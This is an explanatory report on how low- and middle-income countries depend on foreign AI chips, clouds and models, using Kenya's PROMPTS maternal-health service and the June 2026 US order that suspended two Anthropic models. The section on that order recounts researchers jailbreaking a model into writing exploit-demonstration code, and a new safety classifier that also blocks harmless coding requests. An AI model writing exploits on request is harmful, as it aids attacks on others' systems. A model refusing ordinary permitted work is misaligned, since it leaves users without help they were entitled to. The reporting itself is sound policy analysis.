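# Poorer countries' dependence on foreign AI compute and models

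## What does it mean for a country to depend on foreign AI?

A country depends on foreign AI when its ministries, hospitals, schools or firms use AI systems that foreign companies supply and foreign governments can restrict. Most low- and middle-income countries are in this position. They rent or download models, the trained programs that write text, sort messages or recognise images, from a small number of American and Chinese companies, and they run those models on chips that almost none of them can make. Worry about this dependence grew out of an older argument over the internet. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the "cyber sovereignty" policy that China published in 2010, through the European Union's data-protection law, to the claims that governments now make over chips and models. The worry became much more concrete in June 2026, when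 a US order took two frontier models (those among the most capable) offline worldwide.

### One question, from the phone to the power supply

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. The Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health developed it with the government. According to IDRC, Canada's agency for development research, a woman typically enrols at her first antenatal visit and can then text questions from any phone. She might ask, for example, what she should eat.

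Her message crosses a mobile network and reaches the application, the layer that users deal with. This layer consists of the software that receives texts, the records of who is pregnant and how far along, the rules for what counts as urgent, and the nurses who call back. Jacaranda runs all of this. By contrast, MomConnect, the South African health department's equivalent, moved much of its traffic to WhatsApp, which belongs to the American company Meta.

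The application passes her words to a model. Jacaranda's is a version of Llama 3, which Meta trained by feeding a program enormous quantities of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicted that text well. These numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. Meta lets others download them under a licence, which makes Llama an open-weight model. Jacaranda took the weights, trained the model in Swahili and then trained it on more than a million health questions and answers. Further training that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses is called post-training. Running the model to produce a reply to the woman's question is a separate step called inference, which is repeated for every message.

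Rwanda has taken the other common route, hosted access. In February 2026 its government signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, covering health, education and the public sector. Claude's weights stay on machines that Anthropic controls, and users reach the model over the internet. A ministry that uses hosted access gets a far stronger model than it could run itself, but has no copy to use if it loses access.

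Jacaranda's model runs on the cloud, meaning computers rented over the internet, in this case from Amazon. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), has published an account of the project. Amazon operates the data centres, the buildings that house these computers and their specialised chips. AWS does not name the chips that serve PROMPTS, but in *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, Zhao and Samey give those details for a model they built to spot urgent messages for MomConnect. They started from Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, and trained it further on Google's cloud, using 36 to 48 chip-hours per session on A100 chips from Nvidia, an American company. More generally, Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025) reports that US firms design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. A data centre's electricity comes from the grid of the country it stands in.

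So when a Kenyan woman asks a Kenyan charity about diet, the answer depends on an American model, servers rented from an American company, and chips that probably came from East Asia. How to divide these layers is a matter of taste. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the common list of five (energy, chips, infrastructure, models, applications), while Tanner and colleagues count networks, data, technical standards, governance and skilled people separately. Skilled people are easy to forget, but Jacaranda could adapt Llama only because it had engineers who knew how.

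### Measuring dependence

A country's exposure at any one layer depends on how many suppliers it could turn to, how long switching would take, and what it would lose in the meantime. All three can be estimated, at least roughly.

The number of suppliers a country depends on varies with whether one counts companies or the governments that regulate them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for cloud customers, so a ministry that has a dispute with one can switch to another, but all three are subject to US law. CSET estimates that the US has 75% of the world's compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them, and that China has 15%. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal sellers score 0.1. If each country counts as one supplier, CSET's shares give a score of about 0.59, compared with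 0.5 for a market split evenly between two sellers.

Some layers take much longer to replace than others. For PROMPTS the cloud is probably the easiest, because Jacaranda can copy its model's weights to another host, and the Amazon database it uses is compatible with two free database programs that run almost anywhere. Leaving Llama would take longer, since engineers would have to teach another model Swahili and repeat the medical training, though they would still have their million questions and answers. No Kenyan organisation could replace the chips within a useful time. But servers that are already running keep running after their maker stops selling them, whereas a hosted model stops working as soon as the provider closes the account.

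The loss in the meantime can be estimated for PROMPTS. Before AI, Jacaranda had one person at a help desk who answered up to 100 questions a day. AWS reports that the service now receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day and that the model answers 70% of them. AWS is advertising its own product, but *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings*, a 2025 conference demonstration, reports a similar volume of over 12,000 a day. If the model became unavailable, staff would have to answer some 7,000 to 8,400 more questions a day, which at the old pace would take at least 70 extra people.

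Losing the AI's sorting of messages would be more serious than losing its answers to diet questions, because the sorting picks out the messages that a nurse should see at once. AWS describes a mother with a history of stillbirth who texted about severe headaches and blurred vision. The system flagged her message, staff urged her to get medical help, and she had a healthy baby a few weeks later. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports that of roughly 880,000 MomConnect questions, about 100,000, or one in nine, were urgent and needed a person. With no system to sort them, staff would have to read every message to find the urgent ones.

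The daily loss from a cut-off, multiplied by the number of days a switch would take, gives a rough estimate of the total loss. The number of suppliers affects how likely a cut-off is and whether the country has an alternative to switch to.

Importing something is not in itself a strategic risk. A health ministry that buys thermometers abroad relies on foreign suppliers, but dozens of factories make thermometers, a new order arrives within weeks, and the old ones keep working. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) leaves such goods out of its theory of economic coercion because a commodity with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure gives nobody much leverage over the buyer. Refusing imports also has drawbacks. Jacaranda's realistic alternative to American AI was the help desk, which gave a hundred answers a day.

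### Where the supplier's power comes from

A seller can have power over a buyer even though it also loses by stopping the sale. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that both sides lose when trade ends, and power goes to the side that loses less. His leading case was Germany in the 1930s, which accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade while Bulgaria accounted for a percent or two of Germany's, so only Germany could threaten to stop trading. Hirschman also counted the length and pain of adjustment as part of the loss, which is why the time it takes to switch suppliers matters as much as the value of what is lost.

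Hirschman treats a country's gain from trade and its dependence on trade as the same quantity, so the more good PROMPTS does, the more it would hurt to lose it. A government could always lower its dependence by using less AI or worse AI, but that shouldn't count as a success. It wants the same benefit with a faster switch to an alternative or a better fallback.

Hirschman thought mainly about pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman look at the shape of the whole network. In banking, communications and much else, newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and large providers have lower costs, so over time most traffic comes to flow through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but the state with legal authority over a hub gains two powers that nobody designed. It can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and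 it can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

A state needs both a hub on its soil and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In 2019, Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and exclude them through SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. Over the internet, the United States could monitor other countries but had no legal means of demanding that companies shut them out. The June 2026 order suggests that it now has such means for frontier models.

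The theory's account of surveillance fits hosted AI models closely, since the provider's machines must process every question. Zhao and Samey cited the sensitivity of maternal health messages as a reason not to send them to outside companies such as OpenAI, and built a small model that the programme could run itself. They did, however, use Gemini, a hosted model from Google, to draw up user profiles from a sample of the real messages. The theory's account of cutting countries off fits AI less well. A bank can't leave SWIFT on its own because the other banks still use it, but a model is not much more useful to Rwanda when Kenya uses it too, so a ministry can stop using Claude on its own. Ministries stay because few alternatives are as good, and that shortage could ease faster than a banking network could be rebuilt.

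Farrell and Newman were arguing against an older view, most associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that this sort of easing is normal. Keohane and Nye held that networks have several possible hubs and that lopsided ones even out as others fill the gaps. The evidence so far favours Farrell and Newman on cloud computing and advanced chips. The question is more open for models, because published weights, unlike chip factories, can be copied by anyone.

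### Which countries

The countries at issue are those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, which means national income per person is below about $14,000 a year. They include India, Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda, but not the Gulf oil exporters, whose incomes are higher. China has long been a middle-income country too, but it is one of the two powers that supply AI, so its problem is different.

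Rich countries depend on foreign AI as well. Tanner and colleagues list Canada among countries that are strong in one or two layers and rely heavily on other countries for the rest, and France buys its advanced chips mostly from American firms. But France has Mistral, a model developer with large data centres under construction, and it belongs to the EU, whose market American companies want to keep. According to CSET, President Macron called in November 2025 for European public buyers to prefer European suppliers, which could reduce American firms' sales. Canada has less bargaining power, but it still has strong AI research, strong data and a government that can afford a second supplier before it needs one.

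Poorer countries differ in how much leverage they have over AI suppliers. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, lists the possible sources as scarce inputs such as minerals or cheap energy, a market too big for suppliers to give up, and valuable local data. India has data and Brazil has energy. The workshop could not identify what countries with none of these would bargain with. Even for countries that have leverage, the memo warns, it may work only once, because suppliers then go elsewhere. On Hirschman's reasoning, most of sub-Saharan Africa is in Bulgaria's position or a weaker one. Kenya's business is negligible to Amazon, while PROMPTS serves about 40% of the country's pregnant women, according to an estimate in *Jacaranda Health*, a profile by the Mulago Foundation, which is a funder.

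### Sovereignty as a matter of degree

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to decide for itself how it runs, adapts and governs the AI systems that matter to it. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control every layer of AI, although governments sometimes talk as though a country either has sovereignty or lacks it. In their ranking, even the United States does not lead in physical inputs. CSET prefers the term "partial sovereignty", and Stanford suggests that "AI agency" better describes what governments want.

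The degree of dependence is clearest when each layer is considered separately. Jacaranda decides how its model answers and can move the model elsewhere, but it has no say over chips. A Rwandan ministry using Claude decides what to use it for, while Anthropic decides nearly everything about the model itself. Keeping data, models and hardware in the country reduces dependence less than it might seem. Singh and Sengupta stress that a foreign company can still manage data that the law requires to be stored locally. CSET describes how the Chinese developer Zhipu markets "sovereign" packages of models and hardware for installation in the buyer's own country. Buyers such as Kenya have the system on their own territory but still depend on a Chinese supplier.

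Singh and Sengupta have tried to put the idea into a formula. They divide sovereignty into data, compute, models and norms (the fit with local languages and values), and score each from 0 to 1. Spending raises a score with diminishing returns: for data, $D = 1 - e^{-a_D x_D}$, where $x_D$ is the money spent and $a_D$ is how well the country turns money into capacity. The model score $M$ gets an added term, $\theta D C$, so that data and compute help a country build models only when it has some of both. Overall sovereignty is a weighted average,

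$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N,$$

and the weights are a political choice. The planner also picks a level of openness $O$ to foreign technology, from 0 to 1. Openness brings gains that taper off, $g\ln(1+kO)$, and a risk of exposure that rises in a straight line, $pO$. If $\alpha$ is the weight on sovereignty and $\lambda$ the sensitivity to risk, setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal risk gives

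$$O^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k},$$

with 0 and 1 as the limits. The best level is normally somewhere in between, which is the continuum in mathematical form.

I would not lean on the model for much more than that, since nobody has measured its parameters.

The formula for $O^*$ also has a flaw that matters particularly for poorer countries. It doesn't include what a country has spent on its own capacity, so a state with spare servers and trained engineers faces the same risk from openness as a state with neither. In practice, a fallback makes openness safer. Renting from Amazon is safer for Jacaranda partly because it holds a copy of its own weights. A ministry that can only log in to a hosted model takes a larger risk for the same convenience.

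## How much of the AI used in poorer countries is foreign?

The foreign share differs by layer, and researchers have measured some layers much better than others. For advanced chips it is close to 100%. Outside the United States, foreign companies operate roughly three-quarters of data centres, measured by investment and counting only those with a known operator. There is less data on models, and it covers government projects better than ordinary users.

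### Where the chips are

Where AI hardware is located matters mainly because a state can enforce its rules most easily on machines in its own territory. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* adds two smaller reasons: nearby machines respond faster, and data centres bring some jobs.

The best evidence on the location of AI compute is a census of cloud regions that a group around the Oxford Internet Institute has taken twice. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres, named after a nearby city, and customers must choose one when they rent AI chips. For the first census, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the websites and customer menus of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023 to list every region and which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there.

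They then sorted countries by the best chip available in each. Countries with the A100 (launched in 2020) or the newer H100, which are suited to training models, made up the "Compute North". Countries with nothing better than the V100, from 2017, could run models but would struggle to train large ones, and made up the "Compute South". Everywhere else was a "Compute Desert".

The count covered 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Thirty of those countries, 17 in the Global North and 13 in the Global South, had AI chips in at least one region. Apart from China, India was the only poorer country with training chips, and it had them in one region. Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey had only older chips. These nine countries and India together had 15 of the world's 101 regions with AI chips. More than a hundred poorer countries, including Kenya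 and Nigeria, had none.

US export controls, which require government permission to supply a technology to foreigners, explain why China had mostly older chips, but not why Brazil did. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips go first to North America, where Nvidia's distribution is strongest, and that early demand and economies of scale then keep them there.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, repeated the census with three European providers added, bringing it to nine companies that hold about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 with chips suitable for training and nine with chips for inference only. The United States had 26 of them, China 22, the European Union 27 and the rest of the world 57. South Africa was the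 only African country among the 33, and Brazil the only South American one.

Argentina, Chile and Peru had all been on the 2023 list, so South America seems to have gone backwards. Ageing chips may explain this more than closures do. None of the three had anything newer than the V100, so they could have dropped out of a count of useful AI chips as the standard rose.

The pattern holds for data centres in general. The World Bank has estimated each income group's share of co-location capacity (data centres that rent out space to many customers), measured in megawatts. In June 2025 high-income countries had 77%. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China, had 18%. Lower-middle-income countries, such as India, Kenya and Nigeria, had 5%, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

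### Who runs the data centres

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who runs data centres outside the United States. The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries and checked the sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, when they stopped collecting data, they had found 775 finished or planned projects in 123 countries, totalling $360 billion.

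The reviewers classed each project as foreign or domestic by its operator, the company that runs the site or sells cloud services from it. They started from a list of well-known companies sorted by headquarters, with Amazon and Microsoft under the United States and Huawei and Alibaba under China, and then checked each case. A company that had only lent money or sold servers to a project did not count as its operator. They would therefore class a data centre in Lagos run by a Nigerian firm as Nigerian, even if all its chips came from Nvidia.

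| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country (China aside) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but theirs are by far the largest and make up 48% of investment. Richardson and colleagues put the total foreign share of investment at 53%, which seems to include another 5% from Chinese companies. Most of that 5% is invested inside China, where Huawei and Alibaba are not foreign. Excluding their investment in China, the foreign share is about 49%.

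The bigger problem is the 36% with no known operator. Of the rest, foreign companies run about 77%, and American companies alone run about 75%. I suspect these shares are somewhat too high, because news stories about a new Microsoft data centre nearly always name Microsoft, while a small local host can easily go unmentioned. The sample also includes Europe and Japan, so these figures are not for poorer countries alone.

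Among the poorer countries in the review, Chinese operators cluster in Africa (for example, in Ghana, Zambia and Senegal) and South Asia (Bangladesh), while American operators are common throughout the Americas. India and South Africa both have large projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, which could mean local control or just poor reporting.

In their 2025 census, Hawkins and colleagues found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centres on their own territory run by a domestic cloud company. However, the census covered only nine providers, all American, Chinese or European, so no other country could have met this test. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local clouds may contribute meaningfully in their home countries.

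### Foreign law on national soil

A data centre in Nairobi is subject to Kenyan law under the territorial principle, because it is in Kenya. International law also recognises a nationality principle, under which a state may give orders to its own citizens and companies wherever they act. If an American company runs the Nairobi site, a US court can order its headquarters to hand over files stored there, and staff in the United States may be able to retrieve them remotely.

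The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement compel American companies to produce data they store anywhere in the world (SiliconANGLE, 2026). China has comparable laws for its own companies. Even a rich country with strong privacy law can't fully prevent such access. *Sovereign Compute* (ciphertalk) reports that Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee the sovereignty of data against US authorities, even for data stored in France.

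Richardson and colleagues estimate how far American jurisdiction might extend in total. They take a figure of 54% for the share of the world's large-scale data-centre capacity inside the United States and assume that American companies run 48% of the rest:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76.$$

Using the 56% share for AI projects gives about 0.80. Both figures are rough because they are based on money invested or promised rather than computing capacity, and because China's data centres are probably undercounted.

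Jurisdiction is also only a legal claim. Whether it gives the home government control depends on that government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation, and any agreements between the two states. The host state can threaten fines or seize the servers, and a company facing contradictory orders must choose which government to obey. Kenya accounts for a tiny fraction of Amazon's business, so Amazon would usually obey the US over Kenya, but it might not obey the US over India.

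### Who has the chips

The newest estimate of national shares comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips. It used customs records from Taiwan, because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged there. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported the findings in October. The United States has acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% measured by performance but 18% measured by number of chips, because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls. That leaves around 18% of performance for the rest of the world, which poorer countries share with Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

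The 75% and 15% shares in CSET's estimate match Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, which count the clusters located in each country. The new figures count chips acquired, so the apparent fall in China's share may be partly due to the change in method.

Company ownership is just as uneven. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Some of those machines are in São Paulo or Mumbai, so they count toward Brazil's or India's total in figures based on location, even though American companies own them.

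A poorer country that buys its own chips still has to buy them from the same few companies. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. In the review of 775 projects, every AI project with information about its graphics chips used American designs.

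### Which models

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has the most useful count for models. It tracks 185 government-backed AI projects worldwide, with data up to June 2026. About 63 of them build or adapt models, and 25 of those disclose which existing model they started from. Fourteen started from Meta's Llama. Mistral's models were the next most common, followed by Google's and then Alibaba's, the leading Chinese choice. Another 21 projects train smaller models from scratch.

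More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects list a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April, but these projects can still run on Nvidia chips.

These numbers are weighted towards rich countries. The Middle East and East Asia account for over 80% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Llama may also lead partly because projects that began in 2024 had fewer good open-weight models to choose from than projects starting now.

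A tally of government projects can't show which chatbots people use, or how much the share of Chinese models differs between Africa, South Asia and Latin America. The closest regional evidence is on cloud operators, with Chinese firms strongest in parts of Africa and South Asia and American firms strongest in the Americas. Use of models may not follow the same pattern, because Alibaba's models can run on Amazon's servers and a person in Ghana can use ChatGPT whoever runs Ghana's data centres.

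The use of Chinese models is also harder to measure. A company that hosts a model knows roughly where its users are, but many Chinese models are open-weight, and once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer usually can't tell how many people use that copy. Rankings by app downloads or website visits therefore tend to understate the use of Chinese models, perhaps by a lot.

### Kenya, layer by layer

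Most of Kenya's dependence on foreign technology starts before a question reaches any AI system. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) draws on research in Kenya to map who controls each part of Africa's digital economy. Chinese makers, especially Transsion with its Tecno and Infinix brands, dominate the market for affordable phones, most of which run Google's Android. African operators such as Safaricom carry the traffic but rely on foreign equipment, much of it from Huawei and ZTE. Meta, Google and other American companies own most of the popular applications.

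Kenya is one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese data centre operators, and the American ones account for more of the investment. The researchers class Africa Data Centres, one of the companies that appear most often in their dataset, as Kenyan. Of the Kenyan projects, 16% had reported delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, compared with 12% of projects overall.

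Neither cloud census found AI chips in Kenya. A Kenyan developer who rents AI chips from one of the nine big providers has to use machines abroad, and the only ones those providers offer in Africa are in South Africa. The electricity that powers the machines is also foreign, although energy seems to be the layer a country is most certain to control.

The model is normally foreign too. Jacaranda's is built on Meta's Llama, and the main alternative on offer to the Kenyan state, Zhipu's "sovereign" package, is Chinese. Kenyans have a larger share of the last stage, adapting the model and building a service around it. Jili doubts that skills alone can take a country far, and argues that training programmes in Kenya often prepare people for low-paid work such as labelling data, while platforms and profits stay abroad. That seems right about the economy as a whole, though Jacaranda, whose own engineers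 adapted Llama, is a small counterexample.

### What the figures miss

The cloud censuses record whether a region offers a type of chip, but not how many it has. Providers keep those numbers secret, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees said some regions have very few. South Africa's AI region may serve only a handful of large customers at once, yet it counts the same as a huge one in Virginia. The OECD now collects similar data automatically and sorts chips into four levels of capability, but it has no data on quantities either. It also leaves out Huawei for now, which is a serious gap in Africa.

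Censuses of public clouds also leave out private clusters, such as servers that a Nigerian bank or an Indian university buys for itself. These omissions make poorer countries look more dependent on foreign clouds than they are, though the chips in those servers would still be imported.

Other gaps in the data make poorer countries look less dependent on foreign AI. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers rent theirs. A start-up in Nairobi can likewise do plenty of AI work on rented machines that appear only in the American total. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud exports, so this sort of use is common. Smuggled chips also distort the national shares. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 chips, about 3% of the world's compute, have been diverted to China, so the error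 affects China's share much more than Kenya's.

AI use on phones is even harder to trace. When someone dictates a message or asks an assistant a question, the phone maker or app developer may have chosen the AI provider for them. Some small models run on the phone itself, without using a data centre.

Resold access may hide the most foreign AI use. A Kenyan company can put its own name and a Swahili interface on a product that sends every question to an American model, and a survey of suppliers would count the product as Kenyan. Stanford HAI found a similar problem with the "sovereign" products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments, which often change the form of a buyer's dependence without removing it. To find out how dependent it is, a ministry would have to ask each vendor which model its product uses, where that model runs, and whether the vendor could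 replace it.

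## Can suppliers cut a country off, and have they?

Suppliers can cut a country off, and several have tried. Adobe came close to cutting off all of Venezuela in 2019, Microsoft cut off an Indian oil refiner in 2025, and Anthropic switched off two frontier models for every customer in the world in June 2026. Government action prompted all three decisions, and all three companies reversed them within weeks.

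### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block what look like requests for help with hacking.

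On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting two of its models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Nigerian outlet News Times, quotes its terms. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including foreign staff at Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, Anthropic objected but complied. It turned both models off for everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

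The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that officials had already failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test on other models, every one it tried produced the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it holds, the order denied foreigners something they could easily get elsewhere.

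On 26 June, the US Commerce Department lifted its controls on Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, while foreign governments and firms still had to wait, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised the government early access to test new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about jailbreaks and misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in writing a voluntary standard for the industry. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often too. A programmer in Lagos therefore got back a slightly more restrictive product, on terms that Anthropic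 and the government had negotiated.

OpenAI went through something similar without a public order. In late June the White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. OpenAI agreed to the limits but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It released the model publicly on 9 July, after government testing. Nobody abroad lost an existing service, but everyone outside the approved group waited almost two weeks for the new model.

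### A private letter with a doubtful legal basis

Commerce did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, naming particular customers, often in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June letter instead covered every non-American. It is also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

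The rule Lutnick cited is too narrow for an order that broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the two models would serve.

A more basic doubt is whether answering someone's question counts as an export at all. US rules cover sending technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the country. A person using Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best counterargument is that a rival can distill a model, by asking it huge numbers of questions and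 training its own model on the answers, so enough access amounts to handing over the technology. But Harvard Law Review notes that the rules on releases to foreigners exclude finished programs, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from one to its source code.

Handing over unpublished weights probably counts as a release, so the government's legal claim is strongest over transfers of weights and weakest over hosted access. A provider can end hosted access within hours, but nobody can undo a transfer of weights.

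The doubts made no practical difference to users abroad, because a company facing criminal penalties will normally comply first and argue later. When a legal-technology firm sued on 23 June, both models had been off for 11 days. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had sent Lutnick a letter on 18 June with twelve questions about his authority, evidence and criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). None of the questions was about customers in other countries.

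### What users abroad lost

Users in poorer countries lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, but the available evidence suggests they lost little else. Anthropic's less powerful models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best until that week (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). About 200 organisations also kept access to Mythos Preview, an older version of Mythos (*Resilience in Innovation*, 2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations anywhere could have come to rely on it.

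This order never put the health services described earlier at risk. Jacaranda's model in Kenya and Zhao and Samey's in South Africa are built on downloaded weights. Rwanda signed with Anthropic four months before Fable 5 came out, and the older Claude models stayed available. Nobody seems to have documented a hospital, bank or ministry in a poorer country losing a service because of the order.

India was exposed through its workers in a way that most poorer countries are not. The order treated anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident as foreign, which would include many Indian engineers in the United States on temporary visas. It could also affect contractors in Bangalore whose American clients had built Fable 5 into their software. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might pass a foreign employee's or contractor's request to either model,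 and to disable or reroute it. Indian firms could lose work if clients decide that foreign staff are a compliance risk, but there is no evidence so far that this has happened.

Reports of alarm were much easier to find than reports of actual harm. In the Philippines, *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*, published in the *Inquirer*, reported that controls once aimed at chips now covered models. The most prominent complaints came from rich US allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it days later.

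The order may have been a one-off. It lasted less than three weeks, affected only the newest models, and cut off Americans along with everyone else. It did not target any poorer country. Washington's dispute was with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over military uses, and some observers saw the letter as a continuation of that dispute. Hirschman's reasoning is also somewhat reassuring, because an order that hurts American customers harms Washington's own interests too, and those customers can complain to their representatives.

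That protection is weaker than it looks, since Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. By 26 June, the Commerce Department was already letting American institutions back in before everyone else. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises clients to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. Once suppliers can do that reliably, a second order could cut off only foreigners and might last much longer. The legal theory would also cover older models. If answering a foreigner's question with Fable 5 is an export, so is answering it with Opus 4.8.

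### Chips, sanctions, company rules and prices

Export controls have a longer history with chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rest, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, each faced a cap of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027. The cap would have constrained India long before Kenya, where neither cloud census found any AI chips.

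In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. Older controls from October 2023 stayed in place, requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to several dozen countries, including Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam, but not to India, Brazil, Kenya or Nigeria. The diffusion rule would also have created a control category for model weights, and without it Commerce had no standard category for Fable 5. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, found it cartoonish that the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China and keep its best models from Britain.

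Sanctions can cut off a subscription product almost at once, whereas a chip ban works slowly. In August 2019 President Trump barred Americans from dealing with the Venezuelan government. Adobe, whose Photoshop and other design programs need an active account, took a cautious, broad reading of the order. That October it announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela, including those of freelance designers with no connection to the government. It gave customers three weeks to download their files and at first said it could not give refunds. On the day of the deadline, it announced that it had obtained a US licence to continue its service there.

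A supplier may cut off a customer because of sanctions imposed by a government other than its own, as the US company Microsoft did to India's Nayara Energy. Nayara runs one of India's largest refineries and thousands of petrol stations, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither US nor Indian law required it to. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. India's bargaining power did not prevent the suspension. An AI service that staff used every day would have been cut off in the same way, and Nayara would have had fewer replacements to choose from.

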